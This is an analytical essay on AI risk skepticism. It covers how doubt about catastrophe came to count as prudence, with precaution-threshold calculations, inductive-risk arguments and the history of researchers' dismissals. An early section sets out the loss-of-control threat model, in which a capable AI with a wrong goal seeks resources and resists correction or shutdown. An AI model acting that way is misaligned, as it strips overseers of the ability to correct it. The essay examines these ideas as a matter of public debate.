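# How Skepticism About AI Risk Came to Count as Prudence

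## The claim about status and the dispute it describes

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes catastrophic harm, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Scientists, philosophers and company heads have debated it prominently since 2014. Some think the danger is serious enough to work on now. Others doubt that it is real, large or worth working on yet, a position called AI risk skepticism. A skeptic in this sense may think AI is very capable and worry a lot about harms it already causes, such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy.

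The argument about AI risk has led to a second one, about how audiences received the two camps. Some people, mostly on the worried side, complain that audiences saw skeptics as sober and worried people as alarmist before weighing either side's arguments. Their complaint is about standing, the credit for competence and good judgment that an audience gives a speaker. If the complaint is right, doubt about AI risk came to look like prudence for reasons that had little to do with the size of the risk.

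### What worried people fear

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs well across a wide range of tasks, much as a human does. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses human thinking. Only some fears about AI depend on either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes extinction through accident or misuse from extinction caused by AI that pursues goals at odds with human interests.

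AI does not have to be superintelligent to be misused. The fear is that it puts weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups or even individuals. Swoboda and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers repurposed a system for designing medicines, and it generated thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than known ones.

The argument about goals is longer and gets more attention in the literature. It starts from the difficulty of saying exactly what one wants. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then found that he could not eat. A capable AI system with a slightly wrong objective would likewise pursue the wrong thing effectively. A system can also reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps that goal and gains resources, so a capable system would tend to seek those things whatever its final aim. Philosophers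 call this the instrumental convergence thesis. Suppose further that AI becomes able to improve its own design and that each improvement makes the next one easier, a process that I. J. Good described in 1965 and that is now called an "intelligence explosion". If people then noticed that the system was not doing what they meant, they would try to correct it or switch it off, but it would have a reason to resist and would be better than they are at planning and persuasion.

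In late 2014, Luke Muehlhauser wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* that the argument for AI risk doesn't depend on malice or on a belief that AGI is close. He then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the problem. He thought extinction would be a side effect of a system using every available resource for its task. He expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to, but he wanted research to start early because he thought the safety problem would take decades. He also granted that the argument does not by itself establish a serious threat, because the technical problems might prove smaller on closer study, or governments might cooperate as they did over the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

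Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, objected that doomsday scenarios involve a "long sequence of if-then contingencies", and that a failure at any point would stop the catastrophe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes the remark in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of such objections. Shermer is right that the probabilities multiply, but how much this lowers the risk depends on how likely each step is. If each of five steps has an 80 percent chance, given the ones before it, the catastrophe has about one chance in three; at 30 percent each, it has about one in 400. The objection is also much weaker against misuse scenarios, which involve fewer steps.

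### How the subject reached the public

Scientists were already arguing against ridicule of AI risk at the start of the public debate. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, used the release of the film *Transcendence* to ask whether people were taking AI seriously enough. They admitted in The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction", but wrote that doing so might be "our worst mistake in history". They argued that the effects of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it and in the long term on whether anyone could. They also complained that little serious research on such questions was being done outside a few nonprofit institutes.

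That July the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a superintelligent system would be hard to control and might take over the world to achieve its goals, and he examined strategies for making those goals benefit humanity. In August Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* said that such comments were easy to dismiss as overdramatic, but that from so prominent an entrepreneur "they carry weight". The opinion sounded slightly disreputable, but Musk's status made up for that.

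Musk went further at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). He said AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", compared building it to "summoning the demon" and suggested regulatory oversight. He had also invested in the AI company Vicarious and said he wanted to keep an eye on the field.

In December an interviewer asked Hawking about the new software he used to speak, and he replied that full AI could "spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* contrasted him with the "less pessimistic" Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter believed that people would stay in charge for "a decently long time". But he also said that nobody could know whether a machine smarter than humans would help, ignore or conceivably destroy them, so the two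 men's views were closer than the contrast suggests.

The first open letter on AI safety research had a very different tone. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce existential risks, released it after holding a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015. More than 70 people had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), does not mention extinction or superintelligence. It recommends research to reap AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls", and its boldest line is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

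Almost anyone could sign that letter. The signers included Bostrom, Hawking, Musk, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, also signed. Both became well-known skeptics without having to retract anything in the letter. A signature is therefore weak evidence that the signer feared catastrophe, and better evidence that leaders of the field could publicly support safety research in those terms and alongside those people. Musk then gave $10 million for research grants, a gift the campaign group Stop Killer Robots dates to 15 January. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) listed press coverage from outlets including the BBC and the *Financial Times*. By the time the field's own *AI Magazine* printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial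 Artificial Intelligence* (2015) in its winter issue, nearly 7,000 people had signed the letter.

### What skeptics doubt

Skeptics differ among themselves, and some of their doubts are compatible with serious worry. They often argue that superintelligence is centuries away, so working on it now is wasted effort. Yampolskiy replies that safety methods may take even longer to develop, and that nobody can rule out an early arrival. Muehlhauser also expected a long wait, but he was still worried.

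Some people have deeper doubts about capability. They think that nobody will ever build superintelligence, or that the limits of computation will stop a machine from improving itself very far. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought worried people were confusing real advances in one aspect of AI with the enormous task of building "sentient volitional intelligence". Yampolskiy points out that limits on computation are reassuring only if they lie near or below human ability. And the goals argument requires a system that plans well, but the system doesn't have to be sentient.

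LeCun accepts that machines could become highly capable but denies that this would make them dangerous. He argued that evolution gave humans the drive to control resources and influence others, and that engineers have no reason to build that drive into machines. To produce a dangerous robot, they would have to be both "extremely talented" and "extremely stupid and careless." People worried about AI risk answer with instrumental convergence, the argument that nobody has to build the drive in if it is useful for nearly every goal. Much of the technical dispute is about whether real systems would behave that way, and whether ordinary engineering would catch it if they did.

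The computer scientist Michael Littman doubted that safety work could be useful yet, comparing it to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy respond that AI is already in use and that safety researchers have published a great deal. The first reply has some force, but the second does not answer his objection, because researchers can publish a great deal before their work can be useful.

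The last point of dispute is priorities. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI researcher, and Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, have both argued in different ways that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from problems AI causes today. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* added that it encourages an AI race between nations and lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the discussion. Swoboda and colleagues criticized this "Distraction Argument" premise by premise. They found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the surge of investment in AI, and thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Swoboda's coauthor Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the group is not a neutral source, though anyone can check its reasoning.

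Yampolskiy's own taxonomy has six groups of objections: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. He places timing under priorities, and his technical group mixes doubts about capability with doubts about danger. The ethics group includes people who accept that AI may replace humanity and think it should. The group he calls "biased" bears most directly on standing. It includes the objections that safety researchers do not write code, that most AI researchers are not worried, and that public discussion might bring regulation or cost the field its funding. These objections concern who may speak and the consequences of speaking, and have little to do with how machines behave.

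The taxonomy is useful for finding skeptical arguments but not for judging them. Yampolskiy openly opposes skepticism, compares its extreme form to climate denial and wants to reduce it through education. His survey with Ambartsoumean sorts skeptical views by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes from the start that they are mistaken. He defines skeptics as people who doubt the consensus of "the AI Safety community", which people mostly join because they take the danger seriously. He also rejects headcounts when they show unworried researchers, yet offers open letters with thousands of signatures as proof of consensus. His long list of insults aimed at worried researchers ("luddite", "paranoid", "fearmongers") shows that the abuse existed, but not how common it was or how it compared with what skeptics had to put up with.

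Yampolskiy borrows the risk researcher Seth Baum's distinction between intellectual skepticism, which is meant to find the truth, and politicized skepticism, which is meant to serve some other end, such as holding off regulation or protecting a field's funding. Baum also criticizes skepticism, but more cautiously, and has proposed ways to counter misinformation about superintelligence while allowing that the skeptics may be right. His distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply, because one person can have both motives and a self-serving doubt can still be correct. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy promise at the start to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but later concede that they cannot in good faith say whether any skeptic's argument has an ulterior motive.

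### The claim in three parts

Disagreement about AI risk is mostly about causes and forecasts, and much less about morals. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reached that conclusion from the arguments of leading optimists and pessimists on Lex Fridman's podcast. One podcast is a narrow sample, but an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months supported the same conclusion, and it produced little agreement. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by independent experts that treats loss of control as one of several emerging risks, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which early action may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. People who can neither check a forecast nor wait to see whether it comes true tend to judge the forecaster, so standing can matter a great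 deal in this dispute.

The complaint about standing contains three claims, and each could be true without the others.

1. **Skeptics gained standing from their doubt.** The best evidence would be audiences rating the same speaker as more competent after hearing the speaker express doubt, or editors and officials seeking out skeptics because they sounded level-headed. The main rival explanation is that skeptics had the standing already. LeCun ran a major laboratory before he became known for his doubts, so his reputation may have lent weight to the skepticism, and not the reverse.
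2. **Worried people lost standing from their concern.** Ridicule, lost jobs or grants, and silence out of fear of colleagues would all count in favor. Yampolskiy reports one small case: after a paper on deliberately malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted its writers, concerned about its effect on the funding of AI research. That is pressure, though not yet a loss of standing. Prizes, appointments, donations and bestselling books for people who raised the alarm would count against.
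3. **The difference did not simply track the quality of the arguments.** This is the hardest to test, because it needs a measure of quality that neither camp controls. It gains support if audiences waved away careful arguments unread, or accepted from a skeptic reasoning they would have rejected from a worried person. It loses support if the skeptics' arguments were better on the evidence of the time. Later events help only in part, since a well-reasoned forecast can fail and a careless one can come true.

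Standing also depends on the audience. A remark that won Musk thousands of retweets could have embarrassed a computer science doctoral student who made it. Skeptics' standing could vary by audience too. Swoboda and colleagues found skeptics' arguments widely in the press but rarely in scholarly journals, so a position could have high standing with newspaper readers while academic philosophers had barely examined it.

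## Caution in belief and caution in action

The word "prudent" can describe two different habits. One is caution in belief, which means withholding assent from a claim until the evidence for it is strong, as a prudent scientist does. The other is caution in action, which means guarding against a serious loss before anyone has settled how likely it is, as a prudent ship's captain does by taking in sail for a storm that may never come. One person can have both habits. Muehlhauser, for example, wanted early research on a threat he did not consider proven. But a scientist who tells the captain that nothing proves a storm is coming may be right without helping the captain decide whether to take in sail.

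When an expert doubts AI risk, listeners can mistake caution in belief for caution in action. Suppose the expert points out that no AI system has ever caused a catastrophe and that the argument for expecting one depends on untested assumptions. Listeners reasonably credit the expert with rigor, but then they take "nobody has shown this" to mean that the harm is unlikely, and therefore that nothing needs doing. Neither conclusion follows, because calling the harm unlikely requires evidence about its probability, and advising against precautions requires weighing their burdens against the harm they might prevent. Listeners who miss this will credit the expert with good judgment about a decision the expert never analyzed.

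Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, made three kinds of claim within a few sentences in 2024. Swoboda and colleagues quote her telling *El País* that the destruction of humanity by AI was "very unlikely and speculative". "Speculative" describes the evidence, while "very unlikely" is a forecast. Her reason for the forecast was that she did not believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values, but that is also speculation about machines nobody has built. She then said that the focus on extinction drew attention away from more important things, which is an argument about the downside of acting. She may be right on every count, but each claim needs its own support, and a reader who agrees that the fear is speculative can easily accept the other claims without examining them.

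Skeptics are not always cautious in belief either. A writer in Prospect contrasted "AI prophets" such as Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, with an "important, if much less hyped" paper by two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. But that paper, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, also makes predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did, and they expect people to stay in control of it. They openly say that they are describing the outcome they consider the median one and have not put probabilities on the alternatives. That is a respectable approach, but a median forecast is of little use to someone worried about much worse outcomes.

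### How much evidence to ask for

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis depends partly on the consequences of being wrong. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so the scientist has to decide when it is strong enough. Rudner compared the claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. A mistake about the drug could kill people, so we rightly ask for much more evidence before accepting that claim. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves that question.

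In the drug and bomb examples, the claim that needs strong support is that the drug or bomb is safe. Skeptics about AI risk usually ask instead for strong support for the claim that AI is dangerous. Rudner's argument implies that choosing which claim needs strong support is partly a judgment about which mistake would be worse, but it does not settle that choice for AI.

Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists neither accept nor reject hypotheses, and that they should supply probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who announces a probability of 3 percent has accepted the hypothesis that it is 3 percent, which also requires deciding how much evidence is enough. Another philosopher, Isaac Levi, objected that only decisions about how to act presuppose values, and that a scientist as such need only decide what to believe. Philosophers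 still disagree about who was right. The answer matters less for AI risk than one might expect, because on all of these views somebody has to weigh the two possible mistakes before acting, though the views differ on whether that person is the scientist.

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) applied the argument to laboratory research. "Inductive risk" is Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. A researcher can accept a false hypothesis (a false positive) or reject a true one (a false negative), and with any given test, a stricter standard for acceptance reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Heather Douglas's example was research on whether dioxins, a family of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Too many false positives lead to needless regulation at industry's expense, while too many false negatives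 lead to weak regulation that harms public health.

One influential dioxin study used 50 female rats at each dose. If the lowest dose had given cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, the study could not have detected it, so a report of "no observed effect" could have been both accurate and misleading. Pathologists also read the same tissue slides on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumors. The last reading was a review requested by the paper industry, in which seven experts settled their disagreements by majority vote, and the state of Maine relaxed its regulation based on the result. The evidence about AI risk is less clear-cut than slides of a rat's liver, and there too, "there is no evidence" is informative only if somebody has looked in a way that would have found the danger.

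Some philosophers think scientists should leave the consequences of error to whoever applies their work. Douglas answered that the public treats what scientists say as authoritative, so a mistaken assurance of safety does harm whatever the scientist intended. She also argued that officials never see many of the choices behind such an assurance. Still, she did not think values could replace evidence. The horror of extinction is a reason to require less evidence before taking precautions, but it is not evidence that extinction is coming.

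### When a precaution pays

A short calculation shows how far caution in action can depart from belief. Let p be the probability of the harm, L the loss if it happens, e the share of that loss that a precaution would avert, and c the cost of the precaution. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. With it, society pays c for certain and the expected loss falls to p × (1 − e) × L. The precaution is the cheaper choice on average when

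c + p × (1 − e) × L < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × e × L > c.

Dividing both sides by e × L gives the threshold: the precaution pays when p is greater than c / (e × L).

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit, the harm would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and the precaution would avert a tenth of that loss. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of harm is above 1 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 1 percent. Someone who is 95 percent sure the harm will never happen should still take it, because it saves 5 units on average and costs only 1.

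Those figures are invented, but real forecasts fall on both sides of such a threshold. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor wrote before their 2025 paper, the median was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. With the cost and loss from the example, whether each group should buy the precaution depends on how well it works:

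| Share of the loss averted (e) | Threshold for p | At 3 percent | At 0.38 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.2 percent | pays | does pay |
| 10 percent | 1 percent | pays | does not pay |
| 1 percent | 10 percent | does not pay | does not pay |

The rule settles some disputes. A precaution shouldn't be rejected just because the harm is unlikely, or adopted just because the harm would be terrible. Two people who agree about the danger can also disagree about a policy because one of them thinks it would achieve nothing.

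The rule has limits even when everybody accepts the numbers. It counts the consequences for society, but the person who raises an alarm may face quite different personal consequences. It also treats the choice as now or never. Waiting may be wise if better evidence will arrive while there is still time to act, but it is risky if the harm could become irreversible first.

### From "we cannot know" to "it will be fine"

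In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen gave uncertainty as a reason to go ahead with AI and "take the plunge". He pointed out that nobody had foreseen the effects of printing or fossil fuels at the start, and he thought nobody could foresee the effects of AI either. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely. Destruction is easier to describe than a functioning future, so he expected people who argued about the subject for long enough to talk themselves into pessimism.

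The blogger Scott Alexander answered in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to go from "we have no idea what will happen" to "therefore, it'll be fine". Applied to the rule, it treats an unknown p as if it were below the threshold. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, but hardly anybody would conclude there was nothing to worry about.

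Alexander tried to find a better argument in Cowen's essay and rejected three candidates. The first was that extinction is unlikely because no invention has ever caused it. But one could also say that more intelligent human species have repeatedly wiped out their predecessors, and choosing between these comparisons takes further argument. The second was that extinction is unlikely because it is only one of a hundred possibilities. But the possibilities are not equally likely, and by this reasoning anyone could make a danger seem less likely by thinking up more alternatives to it. The third was that we should assume a claim is false until someone proves it. In response, Alexander recalled doctors who said early in the coronavirus outbreak that there was no evidence the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

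These are good replies, but Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is no better than the reasoning he mocks. He says someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. But dividing the odds evenly between "AI kills everyone" and "AI does not kill everyone" is as arbitrary as dividing them among a hundred possibilities. He reached his own estimate, a 33 percent chance of extinction, by thinking about the question at length, and it does not depend on the rule.

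Cowen also had a better argument than the one Alexander attacked. He argued that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway, so giving up AI would not make the world safer. It might hand the lead to China, and it would lose AI's help with other existential risks. He supported work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and had paid for some of it through his grant program. In effect, he was arguing that halting AI has a high c and a low e, which is the kind of argument the rule calls for. But that argument depends on forecasts, and Cowen was fairly confident about the benefits while remaining agnostic about disaster. He predicted that "the good will considerably outweigh the bad" in the same essay in which he denied that anyone could predict even the medium-term effects of such a technology.

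A reader commenting on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* found another gap, arguing that even if long-run effects on society are unpredictable, an engineer can still say that a particular reactor design might melt down. The comparison makes the case for worry look somewhat stronger than it is, since engineers understand reactors much better than anyone understands superintelligence. But it does show that ignorance about the next century doesn't refute a technical argument about a particular machine.

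### When nobody knows the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think that no estimate of the probability of extinction from AI is reliable enough to use in an expected-value calculation. Insurers base the probability of a car accident on past accidents. Astronomers can estimate the rate of large asteroid impacts from the many small ones. AI has never caused an extinction, and nobody has a trustworthy model of how it would. That leaves personal judgments, which Narayanan and Kapoor called "feelings dressed up as numbers" in an earlier essay. Even well-informed judgments in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of 100 or more.

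A forecaster's record on other questions does not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is just as good, except that the rival never gives any event less than a 1 percent chance. With one standard scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better. A forecaster who habitually inflates tiny risks could therefore have an excellent record.

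This is a strong reason to distrust both 3 percent and 0.38 percent, but a much weaker reason to think the true figure is below any particular threshold. One of the essay's readers commented that if nobody knows p, policies should also hold up if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom, so they examined only reasons forecasts might be too high. That choice is defensible, but it is a judgment about which mistake is worse, the kind Rudner described, and not evidence about how dangerous AI is.

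*AI as Normal Technology* calls a risk speculative if further research might show that it was zero all along, though many newspaper readers will take the word to mean something closer to "fanciful". Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals in this class. Their example is an asteroid that in early 2025 had about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the matter. Nobody thought the 2 percent was a reason to stop looking. A speculative risk in this sense is a good candidate for more research, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want.

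They have a better argument about e. Suppose governments let only a few companies build powerful AI. Many products would then depend on the same few models and share their flaws, and defenders might lose tools that determined attackers could still get. If the policy makes catastrophe more likely on balance, e is negative, so no value of p can justify the policy, and a higher p makes it worse. People who think the danger is very large therefore have the most reason to take this objection seriously.

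Very large values of L cause a different problem. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who would ever have lived. If L is a trillion units, with e and c as in the first example, the threshold falls to one in a hundred billion, and almost any frightening scenario is probable enough to exceed it. Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a huge reward. You do not believe him, but however small a chance you give his promise, he can name a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

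The comparison is fair to anyone who justifies drastic measures by multiplying a tiny probability p by an enormous loss L, but not to someone who thinks p is several percent. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1 percent chance of losing billions of lives would have drastic implications, even without counting future generations, but they dispute the 1 percent estimate. The same reasoning can be abused by people who hope for enormous benefits from AI, since a tiny chance of endless prosperity could be used to justify any gamble to get it sooner.

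Precaution can harm people too. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software because it would help criminals, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. In EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cowen similarly complained that worried people were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that was far from certain. The rule does not require certainty, but it does require an honest estimate of c, and it is easy to overlook the people who go without a useful technology when making that estimate.

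The maximin rule, which favors the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, doesn't require an estimate of p, the probability of catastrophe. An article in Lawfare reports wide support among scholars of regulation for precaution on these grounds when a technology creates "a nontrivial risk of catastrophic harm". But judging whether a risk is nontrivial requires at least a rough estimate of p. Without that condition, maximin may not favor precaution at all, since Cowen could reply that a society that turns away from AI might also perish.

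So the rule cannot resolve the main disagreements about AI risk. These include the value of p, whether a given restriction would help or backfire, how much people not yet born should count, and whether a state may limit its citizens' freedom because of a danger that many of them reasonably doubt.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the danger of AI catastrophe, but they look for precautions that make sense whatever p is. They favor resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their proposals include screening orders for synthetic DNA, using AI to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids, requiring reports of AI incidents, and protecting whistleblowers. These measures would also help against terrorists and criminals who use no AI. Their benefit is therefore the sum of p × e × L over many kinds of harm, so they can be worthwhile even for someone who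 puts the chance of AI catastrophe at zero. Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's other proposals depend on that doubt. They would like powerful models to be widely available, and they concede that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

They have since moved further from dismissal. In 2025 they called the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, though expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote in their first tests. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want existing institutions to stay as they are. They want a broad set of defenses, including alignment, and call resilience the most neglected.

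The AI Futures Project replied to the 2025 paper with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The project expects AI to begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years and to become so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's calculations about what it cannot do no longer matter. If that is right, resilience has a serious weakness, because it works best against harms that leave institutions intact, and a permanent loss of control might leave nobody able to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that secure infrastructure would also hinder an AI system with the wrong goals, and that better AI helps people detect deception by other AI. The two sides disagree about e, and only evidence about real systems can narrow that disagreement.

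Resilience also has to be put into practice. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have invested little in it, and that the American federal government is not known for the patient coordination it needs. They doubt that restrictions would achieve much more, because openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. But they accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. A few months would help a hospital a good deal, but only if it used them to fix its software.

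## How AI researchers set serious work apart from speculation

Most people who hear a forecast about superintelligence cannot check it, so they ask what AI researchers think. Between 2009 and 2017, several well-known researchers answered that superintelligent machines were far off or unlikely, an argument that anyone can compare with what AI could do at the time. Some also said that the people who worried about such machines did not understand AI, which signaled that those people did not deserve a hearing.

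Sociologists call this kind of signaling "boundary work." Thomas Gieryn (1983) used the term in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* for the way scientists credit science with selected qualities to set it apart from whatever they consider non-science. Philosophers had failed to find a quality unique to science and common to all sciences, yet universities had no trouble teaching chemistry and leaving out alchemy. Gieryn thought scientists drew the boundary by choosing the contrast that suited the occasion. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed useful facts when he was competing with the clergy, and pure theory when he was competing with engineers. Gieryn did not accuse him of bad faith, because science really is both practical and theoretical.

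Gieryn argues that a profession is likely to do boundary work when it wants to take over questions that another profession claims, shut out rivals or avoid outside control. Early in the nineteenth century, anatomists in Edinburgh shut out the phrenologists, who claimed to read people's characters from the bumps on their heads. Phrenologists could not use the lecture halls at the School of Arts, and their subject rarely got a hearing at the Royal Society of Edinburgh. The anatomists had reputations to protect, but they were also right that phrenology was bad science, so a boundary that serves a profession's interests can still be in the right place.

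### Promises that cost the field its funding

AI researchers learned to distrust grand predictions because their own had cost them money. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British research council that AI had not delivered what it promised, and Britain stopped funding most of it. American military funders cut back too. Money returned in the 1980s, when companies bought "expert systems", programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, but funding fell again when the systems proved expensive to maintain. Researchers call these slumps "AI winters", and some who lived through them stopped calling their own work "artificial intelligence".

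The AI researcher David Krueger wrote in *Facing AI extinction* (2023) that by 2012, after several rounds of hype, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. He said they had narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks such as autonomous driving. Disappointment after the hype is probably only part of the explanation, since specific tasks were also the ones on which researchers could make progress.

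This history put people who worried about AI at a disadvantage. Anyone who warns about superintelligence also predicts that somebody will build it, so to researchers who remembered the AI winters, the warnings sounded a lot like the old promises. But those promises had come from insiders like Simon, so the winters were a good reason to distrust confident forecasts about AI from anyone, including AI researchers.

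### The 2009 panel

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's professional society, convened a panel of leading researchers to discuss the long-term future of AI. Some panelists saw a feeling of urgency among non-experts, stirred up by a book and a forthcoming film about the "singularity", the point at which self-improving machines would transform the world. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems".

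Horvitz and Selman attributed the fears to lay people, futurists and science-fiction authors. They mentioned the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the novelist Isaac Asimov, but not I. J. Good, who had proposed the intelligence explosion and had helped build some of the first computers. This made an idea with a respectable origin in computing look as if it came from popular culture.

The panelists who discussed these fears suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and the reasons for scientists' "overall comfort". Horvitz and Selman's interim report contains very little of that reasoning. They noted that AI researchers themselves found progress somewhat disappointing, which is a reason to expect a long wait for a superintelligent machine but not to think that people could control it.

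Still, the panel was more open-minded than "overall skepticism" suggests. It was as skeptical of utopia as of catastrophe. Its members agreed on the value of research into verifying how complex systems behave, and some wanted to define the intelligence explosion better and study how likely it was. As a precaution, the panel also favored research on criminal uses of AI before there was any evidence of them. But it suggested reassuring the public about loss of control before anyone had done the research.

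The panel was not unanimous either. AAAI listed David McAllester, a professor in Chicago, as one of the panel's members. He thought that machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves, and called this an "incredibly dangerous scenario". According to *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Scott Alexander's 2015 list of concerned researchers on Slate Star Codex, McAllester chaired the panel's discussions of long-term control. If so, the person leading those discussions shared a fear that the panel's chairs attributed to lay people.

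### Brooks and Ng on the distance still to go

After Musk and Hawking spoke out in 2014, the roboticist Rodney Brooks told the public to "relax". His Robohub essay, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), is mostly about what machines could not do. Software could label a picture of a cat without knowing what a cat was. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner made by Brooks's former company, did not know that people existed, though he considered it perhaps the most purposeful robot in the world. He argued that a dangerous machine would need intentions, dexterity and a deep understanding of humans, and he expected all that to take centuries. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence*, Brooks (2015) also warned that people use words such as "think" and "intelligence" with many different meanings.

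Brooks knew a lot about robots, and he was describing real limits. He was less convincing about timing. He cited an analysis of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, which found no difference between experts' predictions and non-experts'. Both groups tended to expect it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing and called the time scale "a completely open question". In the same essay he thought centuries most likely, though by his own reasoning that was also a guess.

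Rodney Brooks signaled that concern about AI risk wasn't serious by describing the worried as "high profile people who are in tech but not AI" and by calling worry about intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering". Neither remark bears on his technical argument about the limits of robots such as the Roomba.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most famous comparison. In an early 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In hundreds of years, he said, people might be dying of pollution on a crowded Mars and someone might ask how he could fail to care, but he had no idea how to work productively on the problem now. He also gave a technical reason to expect a long wait. Translation software had already read far more text than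 any person could in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people, so he reasoned that human learning had to work differently.

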